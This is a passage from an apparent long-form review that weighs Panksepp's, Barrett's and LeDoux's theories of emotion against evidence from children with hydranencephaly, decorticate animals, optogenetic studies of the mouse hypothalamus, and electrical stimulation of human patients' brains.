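Aleman and Merker checked the answers for such bias. They found that 91 percent of caregivers had never seen their child touch, rub or turn to a part of the body that hurt, and that 87 percent said their child never peered around an obstacle. A hopeful parent could easily have answered yes to either question. This is fairly convincing evidence that the caregivers did not invent behaviour, but it doesn't show that they interpreted it correctly. Of the 85 written answers about how the child showed pain, 70 mentioned crying or something similar, so the caregivers were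 inferring pain from behaviour.

The same problem affects an argument from seizures. Sixty percent of caregivers said that their child sometimes drifted into a blank, unresponsive state, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker conclude that the child must be returning to consciousness. But the caregivers observed a return of responsiveness, and the dispute is about whether responsiveness without a cortex involves consciousness.

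The possibility that children without a cortex suffer is serious enough to justify giving them pain relief, even if we can't tell from the evidence what they feel. Merker reports that some parents surprised medical staff by asking for pain relief when their children cried during invasive procedures.

### How the three theories explain the evidence

Panksepp and his allies treat these cases as some of their best evidence. In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012), Solms and Panksepp call the view that consciousness depends on the cortex "unequivocally" mistaken. Davis and Montag write that humans and other mammals still experience the primary emotions without a neocortex. The behaviour supports their claim that subcortical circuits exist, but their claim about experience still rests on Panksepp's assumption that such behaviour comes with feeling. The survey also cannot separate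 his seven feelings, because it put fear and dislike into one question, and most of the signs that caregivers mentioned, such as smiling and crying, show only whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant.

This fits Barrett's view that affect does not require learned concepts. She also accepts that most animals have circuits for fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating (SelfAwarePatterns, *The layers of emotion creation*, 2017). She can therefore accept that Bard's cats had a circuit for attack while denying that it was a circuit for anger. Play is harder for her to explain. It isn't one of those four activities, and two rats have to coordinate inviting, chasing and wrestling each other. That is a much larger unit of behaviour than the brief muscle patterns she allows may be innate. She could reply that the rats learned to combine these patterns using the striatum and amygdala, which they still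 have without a neocortex.

LeDoux's theory is consistent with all of the behaviour, since he expects survival circuits to work without consciousness. A conscious child with hydranencephaly would be a serious problem for him and Brown, because these children lack most of the cortical network that they think conscious feeling needs. But LeDoux already refuses to infer a rat's feelings from its behaviour, and he can do the same with a child who cannot speak. If he does, the child's behaviour can neither count against his account of feeling nor support it.

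### Removing the cortex and understanding its normal role

A steering system must be able to organise behaviour without the cortex, and some subcortical circuits clearly can. Play in decorticate rats is better evidence of this than sham rage, because it is directed at another animal and continues as that animal responds. The rats' mating and maternal care are also evidence, though both are impaired. The children are weaker evidence, because they mostly react and may have some working cortex.

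It is harder to work out what the same circuits do in a normal animal. Cannon thought the cortex usually inhibits the lower centres, so removing it releases them. A decorticate cat may also rage at a harmless touch because it can no longer recognise that the touch is harmless. Either way, its behaviour shows what the hypothalamus and midbrain can do, but not how much provocation they need in an intact cat or whether the cortex normally determines the target.

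Barrett's point about degeneracy applies here too. If a rat can play without its neocortex, the neocortex is not necessary for play, but it might still contribute a lot to play when it is present. Conversely, the rats without parietal cortex pinned each other less, but this may be because they could not feel each other properly rather than because the parietal cortex organises play. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the activity of a subcortical circuit in an animal that still has its cortex.

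## Switching subcortical cells on and off in animals

Panksepp mainly changed subcortical circuits in intact animals by passing a current through them. In 2007 he pointed out that the current carries no instructions, so if it makes a cat attack in an organised way, the organisation must come from the brain tissue it excites. He added that stimulating essentially the same regions produces RAGE in rats, cats and primates.

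Electrical stimulation is imprecise, and researchers disagreed for decades about what its effects meant. They can now use light to switch chosen groups of cells on or off, which has settled part of that disagreement.

### The exchange of 2007 and 2008

Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues (2007), in *Of Mice and Men*, replied that stimulating the brain produces much less consistent results than Panksepp claimed. They relied heavily on a 1973 book by the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein, who reported that many animals did nothing in particular when the current came on, however carefully the experimenter had placed the electrode. Stimulating apparently the same place had different effects in different animals, and one animal could respond the same way to stimulation in very different places. An animal's response also depended on its social rank relative to the others present.

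Valenstein's experiments with rats are hard to explain if a current in the hypothalamus simply makes a rat hungry. The current made a rat eat food pellets, but the rat would not eat the same pellets ground into a mash, although a hungry rat will. If the experimenters took the pellets away, the rat might drink or gnaw wood instead, and it kept doing this after they put the pellets back.

Barrett and colleagues also reviewed Panksepp's seven systems. They thought that PLAY had no well-established circuit and that RAGE covered behaviours too varied to form one category. They accepted that identifiable circuits produce the behaviours in PANIC, SEEKING and FEAR, but doubted that those behaviours are emotional. They also accepted specific circuits for the behaviours in CARE and LUST, but not that each has its own feeling. Even if all these doubts are right, five of the seven systems still have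 circuits that could be part of a steering system.

They were also cautious about applying results from rats to people. The human cortex sends more fibres directly to the brainstem and spinal cord than a rat's does, so a circuit that both species inherited may work differently in a person.

Panksepp answered in 2008 that his critics had sidestepped a great deal of evidence that animals approach or avoid the stimulation. Barrett and Lindquist replied in *Corrections to Panksepp (2008)* that they had never denied that animals do this. They took this behavior as a sign of general affect rather than of a specific emotion.

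The two sides also disagreed about particular circuits. Panksepp said that the brainstem regions for attack are essentially identical in all mammals studied. Barrett and Lindquist pointed out that damage to the PAG stops attacks triggered by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus in cats, but reduces them only mildly and temporarily in rats. They also doubted that the parafascicular thalamus is a core part of a play circuit. Lesions there reduced play, but they could have cut fibres passing through the area. Young rats that had just played also showed no rise there in the RNA of a gene that active cells switch on. Panksepp replied that the protein made from that gene does rise.

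Both sides accepted that stimulating subcortical tissue can make an animal seek or avoid something. A steering system must be able to produce this behavior whether or not the animal feels anything specific. The two sides still disagreed about whether the inconsistent results came from the brain or from the electrode.

### Why an electrode gives mixed results

A current excites every cell near the tip of the electrode, whatever its type. It also excites nerve fibres that pass through the area, connecting other parts of the brain. An electrode in one cell group may therefore activate the group next to it, or a group several millimetres away whose fibres run past.

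This is a particular problem in the hypothalamus, which packs many small cell groups together. The most important one for attack in mice is the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, or VMHvl. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* (Falkner and Lin, 2014), it is about 0.7 millimetres long, 0.4 wide and 0.2 to 0.4 deep. It has a quarter of the volume of the same area in a rat.

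Early experimenters found that one electrode could produce very different behaviours if they changed the strength, frequency or duration of the current, and some concluded that no part of the hypothalamus had a fixed link to any behaviour. Later, but before researchers could control cells with light, systematic mapping with finer electrodes showed that particular coordinates produced predictable behaviours, although one site could still produce several.

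Optogenetics goes further by making only chosen cells sensitive to light. In a typical experiment:

1. The experimenter picks a gene that is active in the cells of interest and inactive in their neighbours, such as the gene for an oestrogen receptor.
2. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive channel into the area. In mice bred for the purpose, only the chosen cells make the channel.
3. The experimenter implants a thin optic fibre above the cells.
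4. Light opens the channels, charged particles flow in, and the cells fire. Neighbouring cells and passing fibres without the channel do not respond.

Other light-sensitive proteins silence cells, and some methods use a drug instead of light. Activating cells shows what behavior they can cause, while silencing them shows whether the animal needs them for that behavior to occur naturally. Experimenters need both tests because activating cells with light makes many of them fire together at a fixed rate, which they rarely do on their own.

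### Making a mouse attack

*Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* compared stimulating the VMHvl with light and with an electric current. Light made male mice attack other males, females and even inanimate objects. The current did not cause attacks, and Falkner and Lin report that it instead produced responses that looked like defence and could make a mouse break off a fight. They think that the current excited fibres from the neighbouring dorsomedial and central parts of the nucleus, which belong to a circuit for defence. An experimenter using only an electrode could easily have concluded that the VMHvl was for defence.

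Later experiments narrowed the effect to cells with the oestrogen receptor, since activating them made males attack but activating neighbouring cells without the receptor did not. Silencing the VMHvl with a drug-controlled channel strongly reduced attacks on other males, though the mice investigated them as much as before, and the attacks returned when the cells recovered. Silencing the receptor cells with light could also stop an attack in progress. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* concludes that natural attacks between males depend on this area, and that activating surrounding regions does not have the same effect.

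These results answer Valenstein's objection that no fixed link exists between a place in the brain and a behaviour, but not his objection about context. When a mouse is alone in its cage, the same light makes it move around only slightly more. If the opponent has its back against a wall, the mouse often gives up the attack, perhaps because it can't reach the spot it prefers to bite. In rats, a current in the corresponding area makes the animal leap at an opponent that rears up, and grapple with an opponent after either animal loses its balance.

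The light seems to make the mouse ready to attack, and the mouse then uses whatever movements suit the opponent, so the effect can depend on context without being unreliable. Falkner and Lin note that the VMHvl has no direct connections with the basal ganglia or other structures known to coordinate voluntary movement, so other areas probably control the details of the movement. The resulting attack is a larger and more flexible unit of behaviour than the brief patterns of muscle activity that Barrett and Lida think may be innate, and it is better directed than sham rage.

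The light does override one part of the context, whether the target is worth attacking. Stimulated mice or rats have attacked anaesthetised animals, potential mates and an inflated rubber glove. In a normal mouse, smells and other signals from the opponent must determine when these cells become active, and stimulation bypasses that step.

Weak light on the receptor cells makes a male mount other mice of either sex, while strong light makes him attack. If mounting belongs to LUST and attack to RAGE, one group of cells serves two of Panksepp's systems. But males also mount other males as a mild form of aggression. The receptor cells are also a mixed group, so stronger light may activate cells that weaker light doesn't reach.

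Results from females are more complicated. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* describes experiments on two strains of mice. Activating the receptor cells increased aggression in Swiss females, whether or not they were nursing. In C57 females, it increased aggression in nursing mice but produced mounting and no attacks in mice that had never mated. Barrett predicts this kind of variation, in which the same cells have different effects in different animals.

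Some of this variation came from activating several kinds of cell at once, as it had with electrodes. When researchers activated only the receptor cells that also respond to neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule, even C57 females that had never mated attacked adult intruders of both sexes, and did so in the middle of sexual behaviour. The animal's condition still matters, because these cells show little activity in females that are not aggressive.

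### A state that outlasts the fight

In recordings, very few VMHvl cells fire when a mouse attacks and fall silent when it stops, although this pattern might be expected if the region controls attack. Most respond during several phases of an encounter, and different cells respond to males and to females. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in the whole population that no single cell would reveal.

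They used recordings from tiny microscopes that mice carried on their heads. The receptor cells contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. Nair and colleagues summarised the activity of all the recorded cells in each mouse with seven or eight numbers, and modelled how those numbers changed from one moment to the next. Within each phase of an encounter, the model is a linear equation:

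x(t) = A x(t − 1) + V u(t) + b

Here x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the population at time t. The matrix A describes how present activity depends on activity a moment before. V u(t) is the effect of outside input, such as the distance to the other mouse, and b is a constant.

Each eigenvalue λ of A gives the rate at which activity fades in a particular combination of the numbers in x. If nothing else affects that combination, its activity is multiplied by λ at every step, so a fraction λ^k remains after k steps. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the activity remains if λ = 0.5, but almost all of it remains if λ is very close to 1.

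Many textbooks write the equation in continuous time, as dx/dt = ax, where a is the rate of change. When a is close to zero, activity hardly changes, so it persists. The two versions agree because a is ln λ divided by the length of a time step, so a is zero when λ is 1.

The time constant τ is how long activity takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. Measured in steps, it equals 1 divided by the absolute value of the natural logarithm of λ. If each step is one frame of a recording made at 15 frames per second and λ = 0.99933, the logarithm is about −0.00067, so τ is about 1,500 frames, or 100 seconds. The table compares this with the time constants for two smaller eigenvalues.

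| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant τ | Activity left after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 seconds | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 6.6 seconds | 1% |
| 0.99933 | 100 seconds | 74% |

In the VMHvl, Nair and colleagues found one combination with a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than any of the others. The system behaves like a ball in a long, nearly level gully. If somebody pushes the ball up the side, it soon rolls back to the bottom, but it stays roughly where it is along the gully's length. Mathematicians call such a system a line attractor, though the one in the VMHvl is only approximate because the ball also rolls very slowly back towards one end.

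The position along the line matched how far a fight had escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the position averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him and 0.82 while it attacked. The activity stayed high during the roughly five-second pauses between attacks and faded over tens of seconds after the experimenters removed the intruder. When they put in a second male 30 to 60 seconds later, the activity jumped and then returned to nearly the same point on the line. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77).

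This persistence meets one of Panksepp's criteria, that a system's activity can outlast the event that set it off. But the recordings alone couldn't show that the VMHvl produces the persistence, because another part of the brain might have kept sending the VMHvl a slowly changing signal.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by activating individual cells. The microscope they needed works only if the mouse's head is held still, which prevents the mouse from fighting, so they had it watch two other mice fight. Watching produces a line attractor similar to the one produced by fighting, and about 70 percent of the cells that contribute to it also contribute during fighting.

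After removing the other mice, they used light to activate five of the cells that contributed most to the slow activity. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. If the activity decays with a time constant of 100 seconds, about 82 percent of it should remain after 20 seconds, so each new pulse should add to it. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2 percent would remain and nothing would build up.

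Activity built up in the five cells, and in others that contributed to the slow activity, until it levelled off after the third pulse. Activating five cells that contributed to a faster pattern produced a brief response, after which the population returned to its earlier place on the line. Activating randomly chosen cells affected neither pattern. Activating a single slow cell also raised activity in other slow cells. Mice in which this effect was stronger had shown longer time constants while watching the fight (r² = 0.87, in eight mice).

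Vinograd and colleagues therefore made a good case that connections within the VMHvl help sustain the activity. In their computer models, fast chemical signals could not keep activity going for long enough, which suggests that these connections use slow ones. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues disabled the receptors for two slow signals, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the VMHvl cells of adult mice. The line attractor disappeared and the mice attacked less, although the cells' overall activity fell only slightly.

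Whether the line attractor controls how aggressive a mouse is remains less certain. Vinograd and colleagues moved the activity along the line and saw no visible change in their mice, but a mouse with its head fixed and no opponent has little opportunity to show one. Losing the receptors might also reduce attacks in some way that doesn't involve the line attractor. A direct test would be to move the activity up or down the line in a mouse that is free to fight.

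The VMHvl has another approximate line attractor when a male mates, and only about 8 percent of the contributing cells are the same as in aggression. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a line attractor in females that tracks how receptive the female is, and that appears and disappears over several days with the oestrus cycle. Cells in the medial preoptic area instead fire in quick succession as a male sniffs, mounts and mates, with no slow component. Nair and colleagues suggest that this area selects the actions while the VMHvl sets how strongly the animal is motivated.

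### Defence against predators

The upper part of the same nucleus, the dorsomedial VMH, helps mice defend themselves against predators. In 2015 the neurobiologist David Anderson and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used light to activate a genetically marked group of cells there. The mice froze, and when the stimulation was stronger they dashed and jumped. The defensive state outlasted the light. Mice in which these cells did not work defended themselves less in several situations.

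Dayu Lin's group in New York then activated the fibres of these cells separately. Activating the fibres to the anterior hypothalamus made mice run and jump, while activating those to the PAG made them freeze. Many of the cells send branches to both places, so one signal can prepare an animal for two responses. This partly answers Barrett's objection that freezing and flight depend on different circuits, because the final pathways differ but can share a source.

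Mice use different circuits for different kinds of danger. Cornelius Gross and colleagues found in 2013 that mice need the dorsomedial part of the ventromedial hypothalamus to show fear of a predator and the ventrolateral part to show fear of an aggressive mouse. Fear of pain, such as a shock to the foot, depends on another pathway, from the amygdala to the periaqueductal gray. Researchers have mostly used shocks to study fear, so they have mostly studied a circuit that a mouse may hardly use when it meets a predator such as a rat.

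Different columns of cells respond to different threats even in the PAG, where these circuits meet. Mice seem to have inherited at least three defence systems that share some of their output, rather than the single FEAR system Panksepp proposed.

### Parenting

A virgin male mouse usually attacks pups, while a father usually looks after them. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard reported in 2014 that both behaviours depend on cells in the medial preoptic area that make a small signalling molecule called galanin. Killing these cells badly impaired parental care in both sexes. Activating them with light made virgin males groom pups instead of attacking them.

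The group later separated the cells by where they send their fibres. Cells that reach the PAG promoted grooming. Those that reach the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the dopamine cells, made a mouse work harder to get to pups behind a barrier but did not change how it treated them. Those that reach the medial amygdala made the mouse less interested in other adults. CARE therefore seems to involve separate signals to different parts of the brain, which control what the animal does, how much effort it makes and what it ignores, rather than a single switch.

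Bodily needs can override this circuit. According to *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2024), a conference abstract, hungry female mice can switch to attacking pups, depending on the stage of their oestrus cycle. Inhibition of the medial preoptic area causes this switch. Recordings in the full version show that many preoptic cells changed their activity when the attacks began, and that the change lasted for the rest of the test. Most of these lasting changes were reductions.

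These attacks fit the idea of a steering system well. A female that is short of food may do better to save herself and breed again later. Her hypothalamus receives signals about both food and hormones, and it can combine them to change how she treats the same pup. The result is also a reason not to treat CARE as a fixed urge that a pup always sets off.

### Play and the need for company

The known circuit for play is the least complete of the four. In 2023, Michael Brecht's group in Berlin recorded from the PAG of young rats while they played or were tickled. Cells in the lateral columns responded strongly to both. Blocking activity in the PAG made the rats less ticklish and less playful, which fits the finding that rats without a neocortex still play. It also supports Panksepp's decision to include the PAG in his PLAY system, which Barrett and colleagues thought rested on poor evidence.

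The experiments do not yet show that these cells create the urge to play. The PAG also organises calls and many movements, so blocking it might stop a rat from playing properly even if it still wants to play. It would be much stronger evidence if activating a marked group of cells made a rat look for a play partner. Researchers have come closer to such evidence for the more general need for company.

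Mice that have spent several days alone interact much more than usual when they meet another mouse. In 2025 Dulac's group described two sets of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus that help control this rebound. One set is active while a mouse is isolated and promotes the search for company, and the other becomes active at the reunion and helps end the search. The two sets are directly connected and work much like the hunger circuits that make an animal start and then stop eating. The mice had to touch other mice, not just see or smell them, to satisfy their need for company.

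Panksepp would probably have assigned the distress of isolation to PANIC/GRIEF, but his evidence for that system came mainly from the cries of young animals separated from their mothers. An adult mouse that seeks company after a few days alone may be using a related system or a different one. Either way, its hypothalamus tracks a need for company that is separate from the needs for food and a stable temperature.

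### Whether animals seek or avoid the stimulation

A steering system must also shape what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. Researchers often test this by switching on the light whenever a mouse enters one side of a box. If the mouse avoids that side during the test, it finds the stimulation unpleasant, or at least acts to end it. If it still avoids that side the next day, with the light off, it has also learned from the stimulation.

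The cells for defence against predators pass both parts of the test. Anderson's group found that mice avoided stimulation of these cells, and that the stimulation could replace a shock in training them to behave defensively. A signal that starts in the hypothalamus must therefore reach tissue where learning occurs, though the experiment doesn't show by what route. Many researchers had believed that the hypothalamus only produces behaviour in response to signals from the amygdala and can't cause learning.

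Part of the route for positive signals is known. In 2017 Garret Stuber's group studied preoptic cells in female mice that respond to the smell of males and send fibres to the ventral tegmental area. Activating the fibres was rewarding to the mice and released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Oestrogen made the cells easier to excite. A hormone can therefore change how rewarding a male is to a female without her having to learn that her condition has changed. Together with the findings on galanin cells that make mice work to reach pups, this is good evidence that the hypothalamus influences the dopamine system directly.

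Attack is harder to classify as pleasant or unpleasant. Panksepp considered RAGE unpleasant because rats worked to turn off the current that produced it. But male mice will learn a task for the chance to attack a weaker male. Cells in the VMHvl become active while the mice seek the fight. Silencing the area makes them seek fights less, and activating it makes them seek fights sooner and then attack more intensely.

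A Swedish group reported in 2018 that activating certain cells in another part of the hypothalamus, the ventral premammillary nucleus, made male mice attack. The fibres from these cells to the VMHvl control the attack itself, while those to a neighbouring area make it rewarding. Because these connections are separate, the value of an aggressive act to the animal can vary.

A mouse defending its territory may therefore be in a different state from a cat being held down. The mouse's state is closer to dominance, which animals also seek out. Davis and Montag thought dominance is learned, but the mouse experiments are evidence against this, because the VMHvl and the premammillary nucleus can drive both the attack and the desire to attack.

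Optogenetics identifies the cells involved more precisely, but it adds no support for Panksepp's assumption that rewards work because they feel good. These experiments also haven't separated one unpleasant state from another. An experimenter could test whether two such states differ for the animal by training it to press one lever after the first kind of stimulation and a different lever after the second, but success would show only that the animal can tell them apart.

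### More circuits than seven, and cells that change

Panksepp's list looks too short. Defence alone seems to need three entries, and attack at least two, since mice use different circuits to fight a rival and to defend themselves. LUST also divides. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes a type of cell in the female VMHvl that responds to the hormone cholecystokinin. Silencing these cells greatly reduced the posture a female adopts to accept a male, but did not affect how she cared for pups or attacked intruders. Silencing the neighbouring receptor cells abolished mothers' attacks but left the posture intact.

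Panksepp also drew the boundaries between his systems in the wrong places. The VMHvl contributes to fighting, mating and the fear of other mice, while the medial preoptic area contributes to mating, parenting and the need for company. Grouping the circuits by the problem they solve, such as "escape a predator" or "drive off a rival", fits the evidence better than grouping them by English words for emotions. LeDoux's survival circuits come closer to this, although the categories he began with also seem broader than the functions of the cells.

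Rolls's proposal that a brain inherits many specific rewards and punishments, along with some fixed actions, fits even better in one respect. But the line attractor in the VMHvl is more than a fixed action, and several of the circuits change an animal's movements, effort and attention together, as Panksepp expected.

Experience also changes these cells, so a circuit with an inherited plan can evidently learn within limits. In male mice, VMHvl cells respond more distinctly to males and females after social contact. When a male wins a series of fights, connections in the VMHvl grow stronger and he becomes more aggressive. Vinograd and colleagues found differences in the line attractor even among genetically identical mice, and think that experience or lasting chemical changes to the genes could explain them.

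This makes stimulation weaker evidence of innateness than it first appears. Most of the attack recordings used sexually experienced adult mice, and Vinograd and colleagues selected males that had already attacked another mouse. Stimulating their VMHvl cells with light shows what the circuit does in an experienced adult, but not how much of it is innate. The strongest sign that the circuits are inherited is that the same marked cells appear in the same place and have similar effects across mice, including C57 females that attack only during stimulation.

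## Brain stimulation and brain damage in human patients

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in people's brains, usually to find out where epileptic seizures start. Unlike mice that attack when their neurons are stimulated with light, these patients can describe what a small current does to them. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes one patient with electrodes across 170 brain regions, including one near the ventromedial hypothalamus. Stimulating the ventromedial hypothalamus can make animals attack, but stimulation near it caused the patient profound shame, sadness and fear, with no rage or anger.

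### A current near the ventromedial hypothalamus

Parvizi and colleagues included sham trials, in which they went through the procedure without delivering current, and found that the effect depended on the dose. The patient was therefore probably not just reporting what seemed to be expected. Recordings from the hypothalamus showed no epileptic activity, so a local seizure is an unlikely explanation.

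They also sent single pulses into the hypothalamus and recorded where the signal went. Responses appeared in the amygdala, the hippocampus, the insula, the anterior (front) cingulate cortex and the underside of the frontal lobe, including the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes. A current in the hypothalamus can evidently affect much of the brain quickly.

Panksepp would expect a current in the hypothalamus to produce specific feelings, as it did in this patient. Fear is on his list, and the sadness could belong to PANIC/GRIEF. Panksepp also included the medial hypothalamus in RAGE, but the absence of rage is weaker evidence against him than it seems. In mice, an electrode in this area produced what looked like defence, probably by exciting neighbouring cells and fibres, and a human electrode is likely to excite them too. One patient also can't show what is normal. Even if half of all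 people would feel rage at this site, there would be a 50% chance of picking someone who wouldn't.

The patient's shame is harder for Panksepp to explain, because he thought people build shame out of simpler feelings. He could say that the current set off a primary feeling and the patient's cortex turned it into shame. The single pulses show that a pathway for this exists. But that would mean the cortex produced at least part of what the patient reported.

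This answer comes close to LeDoux's higher-order account, in which the current arouses the brain and body and the person interprets the result. Shame fits his account because it involves awareness of oneself, and a patient being observed in a hospital bed might easily interpret the arousal as shame. But LeDoux would expect vague distress, and "profound" shame doesn't sound vague. Repeating the stimulation while the patient was alone, talking to a friend, or watching a comedy could show whether the shame changed into another emotion.

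Barrett can point out that stimulating one small area produced three different emotions, all unpleasant, and that the signal reached parts of the cortex that she thinks build emotional episodes. On her theory, the current changed the patient's affect and the brain categorised it. She would still need to explain why the brain never categorised it as anger, which is also unpleasant.

The case is evidence against the idea that the human hypothalamus only regulates the body and triggers actions, because a current there can also have a very strong effect on how a person feels. It doesn't show which of the three theories is right.

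### Bodily responses and panic

Stimulating the hypothalamus usually produces bodily responses rather than shame. Between 2007 and 2019, doctors at several centres stimulated the area around the fornix, a bundle of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, in 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Researchers later catalogued 627 immediate responses. Four bodily responses made up more than 70 percent of the total: a fast heartbeat (31 percent), a feeling of warmth (25 percent), flushing (9 percent) and high blood pressure (7 percent). Fear also occurred.

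Each kind of response came from its own cluster of sites. A computer program could predict the responses from the location of the stimulation, with scores between 0.67 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stimulating the same place in the human hypothalamus therefore has fairly similar effects in different people, at least on the body. The study is less informative about feelings, because the researchers used existing records, and doctors adjusting a treatment may not ask much about passing moods.

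Evidence from the human PAG is older and more limited. Neurosurgeons have stimulated it mainly to relieve severe pain. Some patients reported intense fear or a sense that they were about to die, while others felt pain relief and no fear, depending partly on where the electrode was. The fear fits Panksepp's theory, which includes the upper PAG in the FEAR system. But these patients had chronic pain, and most of the stimulation was not intended to test a theory of emotion.

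Stimulation intended for another purpose can also cause a panic attack. Elias, Giacobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the circuitry of panic with deep brain stimulation*, combined one such case with a review of earlier ones to work out which connections might be responsible. Connections matter here because the place where a current enters the brain need not be the place that produces the panic.

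### The amygdala

If LeDoux is right, a current in the amygdala should change a person's body more reliably than her feelings. Inman, Bijanki and colleagues (2020), in *Human amygdala stimulation effects on emotion physiology and emotional experience*, tested nine patients with epilepsy. They raised the voltage in steps from 1 to 12 volts without telling the patients when the current was on. For comparison, they gave sham stimulation and stimulated the outer side of the temporal lobe. Only amygdala stimulation made the patients sweat more and slowed their hearts, and both effects grew with the voltage. The patients seldom reported any emotion.

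One man was an exception. A blog post from Emory Health Sciences, at the university where the experiment took place, says he found the stimulation "terrifying" and compared it to having a dog about to attack him. He also called it "fun", because he could feel his body reacting as if to a danger he knew was not there. A second patient, stimulated on both sides at once, smelled burnt peppermint and used the words "weird" and "joy".

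The other patients' results fit LeDoux's prediction, but they would be stronger evidence if the bodily response had been more like that of terror. A person's heart often slows when they pay attention to something, and no theory implies that this must produce a strong feeling. The man who felt terror was also the one whose heart sped up, as Fanselow and Pennington would expect if one fear generator produces both the feeling and the bodily response. Inman and colleagues also acknowledge that patients may not have mentioned faint or brief feelings.

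The man's report is also difficult for LeDoux and Brown to explain. They think that fear requires an awareness that one is in danger, yet he was terrified while knowing that he was safe. They could reply that part of his brain represented a danger that he rejected on reflection, but it isn't obvious why he would have stayed terrified after rejecting it.

When stimulating the temporal lobe produces an emotion, it is usually fear. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites an earlier study in which fear made up 84.4 percent of the emotional responses, mostly from stimulating the amygdala and hippocampus. But in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, two patients with post-traumatic stress disorder felt euphoria during amygdala stimulation at 2 or 3 volts, and one of them saw himself floating over places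 from his childhood. *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* also concludes that the amygdala contributes to many kinds of emotion. This range of emotions makes more sense if the amygdala mainly links cues to whatever they predict, good or bad, than if it is the source of fear.

### Feelings from the cortex

Panksepp argued that feelings don't arise in the neocortex, because stimulating it doesn't easily produce them. He was right about the effects of stimulating much of the cortex. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield got responses from 82 points on the insula in 36 awake patients. Thirty-two of the responses involved the stomach, mouth or taste, and 30 were movements or sensations such as tingling and warmth. In a much larger series, only 60 of 4,160 stimulations of the cortex caused pain.

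Some parts of the cortex do produce strong feelings. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman whose seizures began with bliss and a sense of floating. Stimulating the front of her right insula reproduced the feeling, while stimulating her right amygdala made her anxious. Another team found that stimulating a fibre bundle beneath the left cingulate cortex reliably made patients feel good. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulation at seven electrode contacts in three patients caused depression. Four of the contacts were in the hippocampus and three in the insula. *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation* (Yih, Beam and colleagues, 2019) found that the strength of the feeling depended on the strength of the current in the orbitofrontal,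 cingulate and insular cortex.

The feeling that stimulation produces can also depend on how the person felt beforehand. Scangos, Makhoul and colleagues tested many sites in a woman with severe depression, using 10 electrodes over 10 days, according to Discover magazine. Her responses were rapid and reproducible, and ranged from joy to fear. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that current in the orbitofrontal cortex calmed her when she was anxious, but worsened her mood and made her very drowsy when she was low on energy. Two other regions showed the reverse pattern.

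This seems to support Barrett's prediction that the effect of stimulation varies with the state of the rest of the brain, but the current may have done the same thing each time. If it simply lowered the patient's level of activation, it would help when she was agitated and make her worse when she was already sluggish, as a sedative would. That would still be compatible with Barrett's theory, in which activation is half of affect, but an innate circuit could also have a fixed effect on arousal.

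### Spreading current and diseased brains

Panksepp could attribute shame produced by stimulating the hypothalamus to a signal travelling up to the cortex, and bliss produced by stimulating the insula to a signal travelling down to subcortical regions. His opponents could likewise attribute emotions produced by subcortical stimulation to signals reaching the cortex. In *Electrical stimulation studies of emotion*, another of her notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett points out that when stimulating the amygdala produces an emotion, the emotion may come from a distant region connected to it. Her argument applies to every site in the brain, so stimulation alone can't establish where a feeling arises.

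She also cites a review of 64 experiments, which concluded that emotions depend on widely distributed tissue and not on discrete inherited systems. The evidence supports the claim about distributed tissue better than the claim about inherited systems. If an innate circuit in the hypothalamus sends signals to twenty regions and receives them from twenty more, electrically stimulating many of those regions might produce an emotion. Effective sites would therefore be widely scattered whether or not such a circuit exists.

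The spread of activity from the stimulated site is less of a problem for somebody looking for a steering system, since such a system has to influence the rest of the brain to be useful. The relevant finding is that activity starting in the hypothalamus can cause fear or shame, wherever the feeling itself arises.

A current can also start epileptic activity, which then spreads much further than the current. This may have happened in *Laser ablation of human guilt* (2021), which describes a 14-year-old girl with a brain tumour and sudden attacks of guilt. At first she blamed them on real events, such as a fight with friends. Later they baffled her, and she tried to work out whether anything in her situation was making her feel guilty. Current in the outer part of her amygdala and a neighbouring fibre bundle brought on intense guilt. In her hippocampus, 2 milliamps caused distress and nausea,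 8 milliamps added guilt, and 10 milliamps made the guilt much stronger. But stimulating these sites also set off bursts of epileptic activity, and sometimes seizures. Surgeons ended the attacks by destroying the part of the tumour next to the cingulate cortex, and the attacks had not returned five years later.

The letter goes too far in suggesting that guilt could be a primary human emotion on the grounds that it could occur without a cause or a social setting. By 14 the girl had long since learned what guilt was, and a seizure can produce something learned, such as a memory. But she had the feeling first and looked for a reason afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the brain makes an emotion by interpreting the situation. Barrett might answer that the seizure directly activated her brain's summary of past episodes of guilt.

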